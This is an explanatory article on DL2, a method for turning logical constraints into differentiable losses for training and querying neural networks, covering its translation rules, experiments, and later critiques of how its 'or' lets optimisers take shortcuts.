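# DL2: training and querying neural networks with logical constraints

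## What is DL2, and how does it turn a logical rule into a loss?

DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic", is a method for making neural networks obey logical rules, and also a library that implements the method in PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. Marc Fischer, Mislav Balunović, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Timon Gehr, Ce Zhang and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. The user writes a constraint, which is a logical statement about a network's inputs, outputs or internal values. DL2 translates the constraint into a constraint loss, a non-negative number that is zero exactly when the constraint holds. An optimiser can then reduce this loss by changing the network, to train it to obey the constraint, or by keeping the network fixed and changing the input, to find one with the properties the user wants.

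DL2 exists because labelled data do not include every rule that an expert would like a network to follow. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey of the field by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), gives an example from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Every shark is a fish and no shark is a trout, but the training set does not include these rules, and a network that fits the pictures well may still break them. *DL2*, by Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), mentions GalaxyGAN, a network that generates images of galaxies, where the total light in the output image should equal the total light in the input. A programmer could build that rule into the network by hand, but in DL2 it is one line, sum(x) = sum(GalaxyGAN(x)).

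### Networks, losses and connectives

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes pixel values and produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one.

Training a network requires a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient, which consists of the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

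All this depends on the loss having a slope. A logical formula is either true or false, so scoring it 0 when true and 1 when false gives a function that is flat almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to move in. A differentiable logic is any set of rules that avoids this by turning formulas into functions that gradient methods can optimise. DL2 is one of several.

The formulas use the ordinary logical connectives. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and "A or B" is true when at least one is. "Not A" is true exactly when A is false. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

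### The constraint language

DL2 builds constraints from terms. A term is any real-valued expression in the inputs and the weights, such as a constant, a pixel, a logit, a probability, the sum of several probabilities or the distance between two outputs. DL2 requires only that a term be differentiable almost everywhere, which means it can have kinks but must have a slope at nearly every point. A comparison relates two terms by =, ≠, ≤ or <. A constraint is either a comparison or a combination of smaller constraints using "and", "or" and "not".

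DL2 can express a wide range of constraints largely because it defines a term loosely. For example, CIFAR-100 has no "people" class, but the sum of the probabilities for baby, boy, girl, man and woman is a valid term. A constraint can therefore apply to a quantity that the network doesn't compute itself.

The training problem that Fischer and colleagues pose contains a "for all": typically, the constraint should hold for every point z in some region around a training image. DL2's translation into a loss does not cover this "for all". It takes a formula, together with particular values for the inputs and weights, and returns one number. A separate search for a counterexample, an input that violates the constraint, supplies the value of z. (The translation can handle a "for all" over a short finite list, since that is just a long "and".) A constraint loss of zero therefore means that the constraint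 holds at the points where the program evaluated it, and it may still fail elsewhere. Descriptions of DL2 often place it in first-order logic, which has the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", but sources disagree about whether DL2 has them. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) reports that the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues counts DL2 among the few methods with quantifiers, but itself concludes that DL2 "fell short of introducing quantifiers" as part of its language. Both descriptions have some basis, since the training problem has a quantifier that the translation leaves out.

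### The translation rules

L(A) denotes the constraint loss of A. Fischer and colleagues define it first for two comparisons, then use those to define it for everything else.

| Constraint | Constraint loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t' | max(t − t', 0) |
| t ≠ t' | ξ if t equals t', otherwise 0 (ξ is a fixed positive constant) |
| t = t' | L(t ≤ t' and t' ≤ t) |
| t < t' | L(t ≤ t' and t ≠ t') |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
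| A or B | L(A) × L(B) |
| not A | push "not" inwards to the comparisons, then translate |
| if A then B | L(not A, or B) |

The loss for t ≤ t' is the amount by which t exceeds t', or zero if it doesn't. If t is 7 and t' is 5, the loss is 2, and it falls steadily to zero as t drops to 5. Equality combines t ≤ t' and t' ≤ t, and only one of these can have a positive loss at a time, so its loss is the absolute difference between the two terms. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that, because the loss is in the terms' own units, 21 ≤ 20 has a loss of 1 while 21,000 ≤ 20,000 has a loss of 1,000, although both miss by the same proportion.

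Unlike the other logical operators, "not" has no arithmetic of its own in DL2, because the loss of "not A" cannot be computed from the loss of A alone. For example, the constraints 2 ≤ 5 and 5 ≤ 5 both hold, so both have a loss of zero, but their negations have different losses. The loss is 3 for 5 < 2 and ξ for 5 < 5. Computing these losses requires knowing how comfortably the original constraint holds, which DL2's zero loss does not record. Some fuzzy logics avoid this problem because their truth values run from 0 for false to 1 for true, so they can negate a value by subtracting it from one.

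DL2 removes every "not" from the formula before translating it into a loss. "Not (t ≤ t')" becomes t' < t, and "not (t < t')" becomes t' ≤ t. "Not (t = t')" becomes t ≠ t', and "not (t ≠ t')" becomes t = t'. "Not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", "not (A or B)" becomes "(not A) and (not B)", and two negations in a row cancel. Each step moves a "not" one level inward or removes it, so after finitely many steps only comparisons, "and" and "or" remain.

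DL2 has no separate rule for if-then either. As Flinkow and colleagues note, it treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B". For CIFAR-10, a simpler image collection with ten classes, Fischer and colleagues use the rule that if an image's label is "car", the logit for truck must exceed the logit for dog by more than a margin δ. The "not A" half is "the label is not car", and its loss is ξ for cars and 0 for everything else. DL2 multiplies this by the loss for the "B" half, so the rule has no effect on images of other classes. For a car, with ξ = 1 and δ = 0.01, suppose the dog logit is 2.0 and the truck logit is 1.5. The loss is then 2.0 + 0.01 − 1.5 = 0.51, and gradient descent will raise the truck logit and lower the dog logit.

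### Why the loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds

Theorem 1 of the DL2 paper guarantees that L(A) = 0 if and only if A holds. The proof goes through the cases in the table and uses the fact that no constraint loss is negative.

The loss for t ≤ t' is the larger of t − t' and 0, which is zero exactly when t is no greater than t'. The loss for t ≠ t' is zero exactly when the terms differ, because ξ is positive. If the theorem holds for A and for B, it also holds when they are joined by "and" or "or". L(A) + L(B) is zero exactly when A and B both hold, because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero. L(A) × L(B) is zero exactly when A or B holds, because a product is zero only if at least one factor is zero. The remaining rows of the table replace a formula with a logically equivalent one, which doesn't change whether it is true. Every constraint consists of finitely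 many comparisons and connectives, so the argument covers all of them.

Without non-negativity the "and" case would collapse, since a loss of 3 and a loss of −3 would add up to a false "satisfied". (Later theoretical papers often reverse the sign of everything, so that truth is still 0 but violations are negative. The same argument works there, with a minus sign in front of the product.)

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, have since checked most of this reasoning by proving the soundness of DL2 in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Their version reverses the sign and omits negation and the rule for ≠, so it does not cover strict inequalities. Those still rely on the short argument above, which seems hard to get wrong.

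The theorem, however, only determines where the loss is zero, not its shape elsewhere. A function that returned 1 for every violated constraint and 0 for every satisfied one would also meet this condition, but it would be useless for training because it has no slope.

The ξ term equals ξ when t and t' are equal and 0 otherwise, so it never supplies a useful gradient. This usually does little harm, because two computed quantities are rarely exactly equal, and when they are, almost any change separates them. But many networks contain neurons that output exactly zero over a whole range of inputs. If a constraint requires such a neuron to be nonzero, the loss is ξ across that range, and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Because the ξ term gives no useful gradient, gradient descent treats t < t' just like t ≤ t'. Fischer and colleagues set ξ to 1 in all their experiments and found that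 its value made little difference, as one would expect.

### A worked example: is there a person in the picture?

The rule that Fischer and colleagues use to introduce DL2 concerns the "people" sum from CIFAR-100. Call it p. The constraint is

p < ε or p > 1 − ε

for some small ε. It expresses the idea that a network should make up its mind: a picture either shows a person or it does not, even if the network cannot tell a boy from a man. With ε = 0.05, the rule becomes "p is below 0.05 or above 0.95".

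Each half is a comparison and "or" is multiplication. Between the two thresholds, where the rule is violated, the ξ terms vanish and the loss is

(p − 0.05) × (0.95 − p).

Below 0.05 or above 0.95 one of the factors is zero, and so is the product, as Theorem 1 requires. (At exactly 0.05, where the rule just fails, the ξ term makes the loss jump to 0.9 if ξ = 1. It is a spike one point wide, and training will practically never land on it.)

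Suppose the network gives p = 0.3. The loss is 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625, and its slope is 1 − 2p = 0.4. Because the slope is positive, the loss rises with p, so gradient descent lowers p towards the 0.05 threshold. At p = 0.7 the loss is again 0.1625, but the slope is −0.4, so gradient descent raises p instead. The rule therefore pushes the network towards the answer it already rates as more likely, whether or not that answer is correct. If the picture at p = 0.3 shows a woman, the constraint loss pushes p in the wrong direction, and only the labels can correct that.

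At p = 0.5, the loss is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, its highest value between the thresholds, but its slope with respect to p is 1 − 1 = 0. The slope with respect to any weight is this slope multiplied by the effect of that weight on p, so it is also zero. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal at the point between the thresholds where the rule is most badly violated.

This may not matter much in practice, because the point is a maximum, so any small nudge starts p moving away from it. At p = 0.49 the slope is already 0.02, which pushes p further down, and the push grows as p moves away from the middle. Training provides many such nudges, since the same weights also respond to the cross-entropy loss and to the other images in the batch.

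The constraint that Fischer and colleagues train with has twenty such groups, including people and trees, joined by "and", so its loss is a sum of twenty products. Suppose the network assigns a picture a probability of 0.6 for people, 0.4 for trees and 0 for the other groups. Eighteen of the products are zero and the other two are 0.1925 each, for a total of 0.385. The slope of the loss is −0.2 with respect to the people probability and 0.2 with respect to the trees probability, so a descent step moves probability from trees to people.

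## How does DL2 train and query networks, and how well did it work?

The twenty-group rule applies to one picture at a time, so training can use the rule's loss directly. Other constraints cover every point in a region, such as all the images that differ slightly from a training image. For these, DL2 uses an adversary to search the region for a counterexample, then an optimiser to change the network's weights so that the constraint holds at that point.

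### The two players

Let φ(x, z, θ) be a constraint on a training example x, an additional point z and the weights θ. Fischer and colleagues look for weights that maximise the share of examples x for which φ holds at every z. With the weights fixed, an adversary changes z to minimise L(not φ), the loss of the negated constraint. This loss is zero exactly when z is a counterexample (Theorem 1). The optimiser then fixes the resulting point z\* and changes θ to reduce L(φ) there.

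The loss that DL2's adversary minimizes is zero at every counterexample, however mild, so it doesn't favor worse violations over milder ones. The adversary may therefore stop at a point that only just violates the constraint and leave worse ones for later rounds. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, instead searches for the point where the network's loss is highest.

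Algorithm 1 in the DL2 paper puts the two players together:

1. Separate the negated constraint into a simple region B and a remainder ψ.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples.
3. For each example x, use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a point z\* in B that makes L(ψ) as small as possible.
4. Take one gradient step on the weights to reduce L(φ) at x and z\*, then return to step 2.

If the constraint has no z, there is nothing to search for and step 3 drops out.

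An example shows why the algorithm needs step 1. Suppose that whenever z is within ε of x, the logit for the correct class y should exceed δ. The distance here is the maximum norm, ‖x − z‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. A counterexample is a z that lies inside the region and has a logit of at most δ, so the adversary's loss would be

max(0, ‖x − z‖∞ − ε) + max(0, logit(z)_y − δ).

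The two terms have different scales. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the first term cannot exceed 1, but the second could easily be 10. Gradient descent tends to reduce mainly one term, and it can end up with an image that has a low logit but lies far outside the region.

DL2 removes the first term and enforces the region by projection. PGD takes a step that reduces the second term, then moves z to the nearest point inside the region. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its starting value. If ε is 0.3 and a pixel started at 0.5, a step to 0.9 is clipped to 0.8. DL2 also uses projection for line segments and for balls under two other common measures of distance, because all of these have fast projections.

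The constraint loss alone usually can't train a classifier. A network that gives the same output for every image is useless, but it satisfies any rule about outputs not changing too fast. For classifiers, Fischer and colleagues therefore minimise cross-entropy plus λ times the constraint loss, with λ between 0.01 and 0.6 depending on the experiment. Choosing λ takes many training runs. Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 values for each combination of dataset, constraint and logic, and accuracy rose and fell irregularly as λ changed. The best value for DL2 was 0.4 on one task and 7 on another. They also found that a poor choice of λ could make a good logic score below a bad one, which is a reason to be cautious about any comparison between logics.

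### Training results

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and random graphs. The table shows the main results except those for global robustness, which need more explanation. Where a cell has two percentages, the first is prediction accuracy and the second is constraint accuracy.

| Experiment | Baseline | DL2 |
|---|---|---|
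| CIFAR-100 group rule, with labels for 20% of the training images and a further 60% unlabelled | 45.20% / 74.80% | 47.40% / 90.85% |
| Shortest paths in 15-node graphs, without labels | error 0.668 | error 0.103 |
| Global Lipschitz, MNIST | 99.62% / 0.00% | 99.56% / 100.00% |
| Global Lipschitz, Fashion-MNIST | 92.79% / 0.00% | 81.10% / 98.64% |
| Global Lipschitz, CIFAR-10 | 92.11% / 0.00% | 92.05% / 99.55% |
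| Segment, MNIST | 98.27% / 17.58% | 97.60% / 42.19% |
| Segment, Fashion-MNIST | 88.58% / 21.24% | 87.77% / 53.16% |

For global constraints, constraint accuracy is the share of cases in which an adversarial attack failed to find a counterexample. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* and prefer the name "constraint security". An attack is at least a harder test than random sampling. In their experiments, randomly chosen points satisfied two robustness constraints in more than 98% of cases, a figure they considered deceptively high.

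The CIFAR-100 experiment computed the cross-entropy loss on labelled images and the constraint loss on unlabelled images. Prediction accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, so the group rule provided information that the network had not learned from the labels. The baseline did not use the unlabelled images, so the experiment doesn't show that the group rule is a better way to use them than the alternatives.

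The shortest-path network learned to predict the distance from one source node to every other node, using 300 graphs and no correct answers. The constraint sets the source's distance to 0, forbids negative distances, and requires that no node be more than one step farther away than any of its neighbours. It also requires every node except the source to have a neighbour exactly one step closer (evidently the intended reading of the formula). Together these rules determine every distance, so the constraint contains as much information as the labels would. The mean squared error was 0.103, a typical error of about a third of a step, which is close to the 0.0895 of a network trained on labels. The baseline in the table guesses 1 for every node. This result demonstrates the translation well, but few practical rules determine the answer so completely.

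A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the output can change. Here the distance between the logits at two points had to be less than L times the distance between the points, for all pairs of points near two training images. Errors on Fashion-MNIST rose from about 7 in 100 images to 19 in 100, although Fischer and colleagues describe the general loss of prediction accuracy as slight. They connect the loss with earlier work that found a conflict between robustness and accuracy. A constraint accuracy near 100% does not mean that the constraint can be proved. When Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with a Lipschitz constraint, a verifier, which tries to prove a property for a whole region, did not confirm the constraint around any test image.

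DL2 had the most trouble with the Segment constraint. For inputs on the line between two nearby training examples with different labels, this constraint requires the network's probabilities to be close to a correspondingly weighted average of its probabilities at the two ends. The test was fairly loose, because with the threshold that Fischer and colleagues used, a network with confident predictions at both ends could pass by jumping from one label to the other halfway along. DL2 more than doubled constraint accuracy, but on MNIST the constraint still failed in more than half of cases.

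Fischer and colleagues also tested training-set constraints, which refer only to training examples. Flinkow and colleagues note that some of these left little room for improvement. One CIFAR-10 constraint combined five rules, such as that a car should resemble a truck more than a dog. The baseline already had a constraint accuracy of 93.67%, and DL2 raised it to 99.68%. The global version had a larger margin and covered a neighbourhood of each image. There, DL2 raised constraint accuracy from 50.47% to 99.42%, while prediction accuracy fell from 91.89% to 88.99%.

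Global constraints also slow training. The DL2 paper says training with them takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training, but its timings vary widely. Global robustness on CIFAR-10 fits the estimate, with each pass through the data taking 419 seconds instead of 41. On MNIST, the time per pass rose from 14.23 to 866.19 seconds, a factor of 61, so the full 200 passes would take about two days instead of 47 minutes. Fischer and colleagues attribute the overhead to the projections. The number of PGD steps seems a likelier cause, since each step runs the network forwards and backwards, and the MNIST experiment used 50 steps while CIFAR-10 used 7. That can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST Lipschitz experiment also used 50 steps and was less than six times slower than its baseline.

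### The disputed robustness result

The global robustness result looks like the best in the paper. On CIFAR-10, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, constraint accuracy rose from 0% to 99.95% and prediction accuracy stayed at 92.18%. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks with changes about a tenth as large, and even then making a network robust tends to lower its accuracy.

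The experiment cannot have tested the formula printed in the paper. That formula requires the logarithm of the correct class's probability to exceed δ, which the paper sets to 0.52. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and no network could satisfy the constraint.

Casadio and colleagues take 0.52 to be a threshold on the probability itself, but this doesn't fit the results either. A class with more than half the probability is always the network's top choice, and each image lies inside its own region, so a network that meets the threshold throughout the region must also label the image correctly. If both percentages come from the same images, constraint accuracy could not be higher than prediction accuracy. It was higher on all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, constraint accuracy was 99.91% and prediction accuracy was 92.93%.

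A threshold on the raw logit would fit, and the DL2 paper uses that form of the constraint when it explains projection. But it would be a very weak test, since a network that gives the correct class a logit of 0.6 still misclassifies the input if another class has a logit of 5. Adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a network could satisfy the rule by raising them all without becoming more robust. That would also explain why prediction accuracy did not change. The paper does not make clear which quantity the experiment used, so the 99.95% is poor evidence that DL2 made the network robust.

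Casadio and colleagues object to the rule even as they interpret it, because it mixes robustness with correctness. Suppose a network labels a picture of a cat as "dog" and gives the same answer for every image in the region. The network is robust but wrong, and the constraint loss penalises it. Cross-entropy already penalises wrong labels, so λ no longer sets the weight of robustness alone. They prefer to compare the network's output at z with its output at x and require the difference to be small.

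Their experiments partly support this proposal. They trained small Fashion-MNIST networks and used a verifier to check how often the label stayed correct throughout the region. The label stayed correct for 2.0% of test images with either the 0.52 rule or their preferred rule, compared with 1.5% with neither. The two rules differed in how often the output stayed close to its original value, which was 65.8% of images with their preferred rule and 1.0% with the 0.52 rule.

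They also argue that DL2 can't express "the label is y" because picking the largest output isn't differentiable, so it needs a threshold like 0.52. This seems mistaken, because DL2 can require the score for y to exceed the score for each other class, and its query language does this.

### Asking a network for an input

A query keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input. The syntax resembles SQL, the standard language for databases. The following query, based on one of Fischer and colleagues' templates, looks for an image that two digit classifiers label differently:

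```
find i[28, 28]
where i in [0, 1],
      class(NN1(i)) = 9,
      class(NN2(i)) = 8,
      ‖i - nine‖∞ < 0.1
init i = nine
return i
```

The "find" line declares an unknown image i of 28 by 28 pixels. The "where" lines contain the constraint, with commas meaning "and". Pixels must lie between 0 and 1, the first network must classify i as a 9 and the second as an 8, and each pixel must differ by less than 0.1 from the same pixel in an existing picture called nine. The "init" line starts the search from that picture, and the "return" line specifies the output. Both lines are optional. "Return" is useful when the user wants to see something other than the unknown. In an example from the DL2 code's documentation, Fischer and colleagues search for the 100 random numbers fed into an image generator and return the generated image.

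To answer a query, DL2 translates the constraint into a loss and minimises it until it reaches zero or time runs out. It uses L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients and accepts upper and lower bounds on each variable. L-BFGS-B takes longer per step than plain gradient descent, but this is practical for queries because they don't have to process a batch of training data.

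Large constraints make the search harder, so DL2 simplifies them. In the example, "i in [0, 1]" stands for 1,568 comparisons, two for each pixel. DL2 removes these from the loss and gives them to the optimiser as bounds. It also rewrites the maximum norm as a separate limit on each pixel. The norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient would correct one pixel at a time. With separate limits, the search can correct every pixel that is over its limit at once. If the search makes no progress for a while, DL2 restarts it from a new random point.

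Fischer and colleagues tested 18 query templates on five image datasets, with ten versions of each template per dataset and a limit of 120 seconds per query. The datasets included German traffic signs and ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Two templates did not run on ImageNet, because one needed an image generator and the other a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. DL2 completed 835 of the remaining 880 queries. Excluding the first template, which only runs a network on a given input, gives a fairer count of 785 out of 830, or about 95%. Successful ImageNet searches took between 3 and 40 seconds on average, depending on the template.

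Templates 6, 11 and 13, the only three that limit the maximum-norm distance from a given picture, account for 33 of the 45 failures across all datasets. On ImageNet, they succeeded in 1, 1 and 0 of their ten versions each, while almost every other query succeeded. For an ImageNet photograph, DL2 rewrites the distance limit as 150,528 separate conditions in the loss, which is probably why the search fails. DL2 might avoid this by giving the limit to the optimiser directly as upper and lower bounds on each pixel, much as it uses projection for the same kind of region in training.

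Another experiment increased the number of constraints. DL2 had to find a change to an image of a nine that would make a classifier label it as a different digit. The change also had to increase steadily from left to right along the rows, from top to bottom along the columns, or both. With 756 ordering constraints, on either all rows or all columns, DL2 found a solution for each of the nine target digits. With both sets, 1,512 constraints in all, it found a solution for one digit within the 300-second limit.

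Nobody knows whether the other eight queries have solutions. A user can check any input DL2 returns by running the network on it, but a failed search doesn't show that no solution exists. Constraint accuracy for global constraints has the same limitation, because every failed search for a counterexample counts as the constraint being satisfied.

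## Where does DL2's translation mislead the optimiser?

Theorem 1 covers only a loss of exactly zero. Single examples often reach zero, but a whole training run usually doesn't, because the optimiser must also reduce cross-entropy and some examples keep violating the constraint. So for most of training, it matters whether a lower loss means the network is closer to satisfying the constraint. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, point out that Theorem 1 does not explain why a lower loss should mean this, and they call a guarantee for zero alone "of little use".

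### A lower loss can be a worse result

DL2 calculates the loss of "A or B" by multiplying the losses of A and B. If A has a loss of 2 and B has a loss of 3, "A or B" has a loss of 6, even though it is easier to satisfy than A because satisfying B is also enough. When both losses are below 1, the product is too small instead. Two options with losses of 0.1 each have a combined loss of only 0.01.

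The product can also give a lower loss to the network that is further from satisfying "A or B". If one network misses A by 0.1 and B by 3, its loss is 0.3. If another misses them by 0.4 and 0.5, its loss is only 0.2, even though its smaller miss is four times the first network's.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, call the missing property monotonicity. In a monotone translation, if one constraint implies another, the stronger one never has the smaller loss. DL2's "and" satisfies this because it adds B's non-negative loss to A's, so "A and B" never has a smaller loss than A. Its "or" violates it whenever A fails and B's loss exceeds 1, because "A or B" then has a larger loss than A.

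Monotonicity also requires equivalent constraints to have equal losses, because each implies the other. But in DL2, the loss depends on how the user writes the constraint. "A and A" has twice the loss of A, which is the same as doubling λ for that condition, and "A or A" has the square of A's loss.

The choice of units also affects the optimiser, and adjusting λ cannot always undo the effect. If each part of "A and (B or C)" has a loss of 0.5, the total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5), and the "or" contributes a third of it. If the user switches every measurement from centimetres to millimetres, the total becomes 5 + (5 × 5), and the "or" contributes five-sixths. The constraint is the same, but the optimiser now works mainly on the "or" instead of on A.

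### Why "or" favours the easier option

DL2 gives "A or B" the loss ab, where a and b are the losses of A and B. The slope of this product is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. When a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, gradient descent therefore puts nine times as much weight on reducing the loss of A, which nearly holds already, as on reducing the loss of B.

If the network can change the two losses independently and with equal ease, b hardly falls. Loss a falls at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, so b² − a² stays constant at 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80. By the time a reaches zero, b has fallen only from 0.9 to √0.80, or about 0.894, and the constraint then has no further effect on training.

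This is often reasonable. In the CIFAR-100 group rule, it means going with the network's current best guess. It is riskier for if-then rules, because the optimiser can satisfy "if A then B" by making A false.

Take the rule "if t > 0.5 then u > 0.5", where t and u are probabilities. DL2 turns it into "t ≤ 0.5 or u > 0.5", and the loss of a violated rule is

(t − 0.5) × (0.5 − u).

The slope with respect to t is 0.5 − u, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers t and pushes the "if" part towards false. It also raises u, the "then" part, with a push of t − 0.5. When t = 0.6 and u = 0, the push to lower t is five times as strong as the push to raise u. Even at t = 1 the two are only equal, so a network that starts with u near zero is never pushed more strongly to raise u, as intended, than to lower t.

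The softmax can make optimisation even harder, because the slope of a probability u with respect to its own logit is u(1 − u), which is almost zero when u is near zero. It is therefore hard to raise the probability of a class that the network has ruled out, even when the constraint loss penalises that low probability.

### Shortcuts in practice

Li and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on MNIST. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training data and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. With DL2, the network satisfied the rule for 91.3% of sixes, up from 27.4% without the rule. But it did so only by predicting that the rotated image was not a 9, and it never recognised a 6. Its prediction accuracy was 89.3%, against 89.4% for the baseline. About one digit in ten is a 6, so this is close to the best possible score for a network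 that never predicts one.

The set-up especially favoured the shortcut because none of the labelled images was a 6. Cross-entropy therefore lowered the probability of 6 on all of them, and the rule had to counteract this. The DL2 network was also less accurate than the baseline on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, at 69.9% against 75.4%.

DL2's product cannot be the whole explanation, because other methods failed in the same way. Semantic loss, which Li and colleagues describe as monotone, does not use this product. A network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule for 97.0% of sixes but also never predicted a six, so monotonicity evidently does not prevent shortcuts.

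Their own method gives each part of an "and" or an "or" a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The loss is the weighted sum of the parts' losses. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights in an "or" to reduce this sum, while gradient ascent adjusts those in an "and" to increase it. Once the weights settle, the loss of an "or" equals the smallest of its parts' losses, and the loss of an "and" equals the largest. For example, if A has a loss of 2 and B has a loss of 3, "A or B" has a loss of 2.

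On MNIST, this network reached 98.8% accuracy and labelled 97.7% of the sixes correctly. The equal starting weights may have helped, since they give both options equal influence at first, however far each is from holding. The settled formula instead puts all the weight on the option with the smaller loss. The method also replaces the fixed λ with a weight recomputed from recent constraint losses, so the comparison with DL2 changes two things at once.

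The table shows the main comparisons. In each pair of figures, the first is prediction accuracy (or mean squared error, for the graphs) and the second is constraint accuracy. A single figure is constraint accuracy.

| Task | Baseline | DL2 | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without labels for 6 | 89.4% / 27.4% | 89.3% / 91.3% | 98.8% / 98.9% |
| Formulas, 2% labelled, 80% unlabelled | 57.4% / 64.0% | 62.9% / 57.5% | 65.1% / 82.4% |
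| Formulas, 5% labelled, 20% unlabelled | 75.6% / 81.5% | 79.3% / 86.6% | 79.5% / 92.8% |
| Shortest paths in weighted graphs | error 8.90 / 43.9% | error 14.21 / 65.3% | error 7.09 / 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 63.0% | 31.2% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 48.5% | 78.4% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet100 | 39.7% | 62.2% | 88.2% |

In the formula task, the network read handwritten arithmetic, and the rule was that two operators, such as + and ×, cannot be next to each other. DL2 improved accuracy in both settings, but with 2% of the labels, constraint accuracy, which measures how often the network follows the rule, fell by 6.5 percentage points.

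The graph result is worse for DL2. The rules required the distance between two nodes to be the same in both directions and no longer than any route through a third node. DL2 made the network obey them more often but raised its error by 60%. Unlike the rules in the 2019 shortest-path experiment, these can be satisfied by a network that predicts zero for every distance. The networks here did not do that. Li and colleagues found that those trained with existing methods fitted the training graphs almost perfectly but did badly on new ones.

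In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, DL2 halved constraint accuracy with VGG16, one of three network designs, which is the opposite of the 2019 result. They used a stricter version of the rule, which required each group's total probability to be within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Strictness alone does not explain the drop, since DL2 comfortably beat the baseline on the other two designs under the same rule. A badly chosen λ could cause this, so the VGG16 result is weak evidence against the translation itself. The MNIST result is stronger evidence because it shows how the network satisfied the rule as well as how often.

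### The case for DL2's product

Li and colleagues also object that the product creates extra flat points where gradient descent can get stuck. They give the example "v = 1 or v = 2 or v = 3" and place the flat points at 1.5 and 2.5, but the product |v − 1| × |v − 2| × |v − 3| is flat at about 1.42 and 2.58. Both points are peaks, like the one at p = 0.5 in the group rule, so a small nudge is enough to leave them.

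Another of their examples counts in DL2's favour. They use "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2" to show the weakness of taking the smaller loss. At v = 0, the smaller loss belongs to v² ≤ −1, which no real number satisfies, and its slope is zero, so the search stops there. DL2 multiplies the two losses, so both options affect the slope. Below v = 2/3, its loss is (v² + 1) × (2 − 3v), which has a slope of −3 at v = 0 and keeps falling until v = 2/3, where the constraint holds.

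Li and colleagues prove the monotonicity guarantee for their translation once the weights have settled, but the proof appears to need terms that can vary independently of one another. For example, "(v ≤ 0 or v ≥ 10) and v ≥ 1" is equivalent to "v ≥ 10", but at v = 0.5 the first has a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of 9.5.

### What a logic for training can and cannot have

Ślusarz and colleagues built a common language for expressing DL2 and its rivals so that their properties can be compared, and Affeldt and colleagues used a version of it for their Coq proofs. Besides soundness, Affeldt and colleagues proved that DL2 has a property called shadow-lifting, which means roughly that improving one part of an "and" improves the whole. The exact condition is that, when all the parts have the same nonzero value, the slope of the "and" with respect to each part is positive. DL2 adds the losses,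 so each slope is 1. Taking the largest loss fails this condition because improving any other part doesn't change the result. Li and colleagues' "and" therefore has this weakness once its weights settle.

Checking for shadow-lifting would not have revealed the problem with "or", because Affeldt and colleagues define the property only for "and", and only where all the parts are equal. Even the same check applied to "or" would miss the problem, since the product pushes the optimiser equally towards both options unless their losses differ, which is when the nine-to-one imbalance appears.

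Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed a rival logic, proved that no "and" can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting at once, as Affeldt and colleagues give the result. Associative means that the grouping of the parts does not matter, and idempotent means that "A and A" has the same value as A. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) leaves out idempotence, which cannot be right, because addition is both associative and shadow-lifting.

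A short argument shows why, for an "and" of two parts with a smooth value g(a, b):

- Idempotence means g(a, a) = a. Raising both parts together by a small amount raises the result by the same amount, so the two slopes at (a, a) must add up to 1.
- Associativity and idempotence together make "A and (A and B)" equal to "A and B", so g(a, g(a, b)) = g(a, b). If s is the slope with respect to the second part at b = a, the left side has slope s × s and the right side has slope s. Shadow-lifting makes s positive, so s = 1.
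- By the same reasoning, the slope with respect to the first part is also 1. The two slopes then add up to 2, which contradicts the first step.

DL2 avoids the contradiction by giving up idempotence, so repeating a condition doubles its loss. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity instead. DL2's choice seems less troublesome for a user who can avoid writing the same condition twice.

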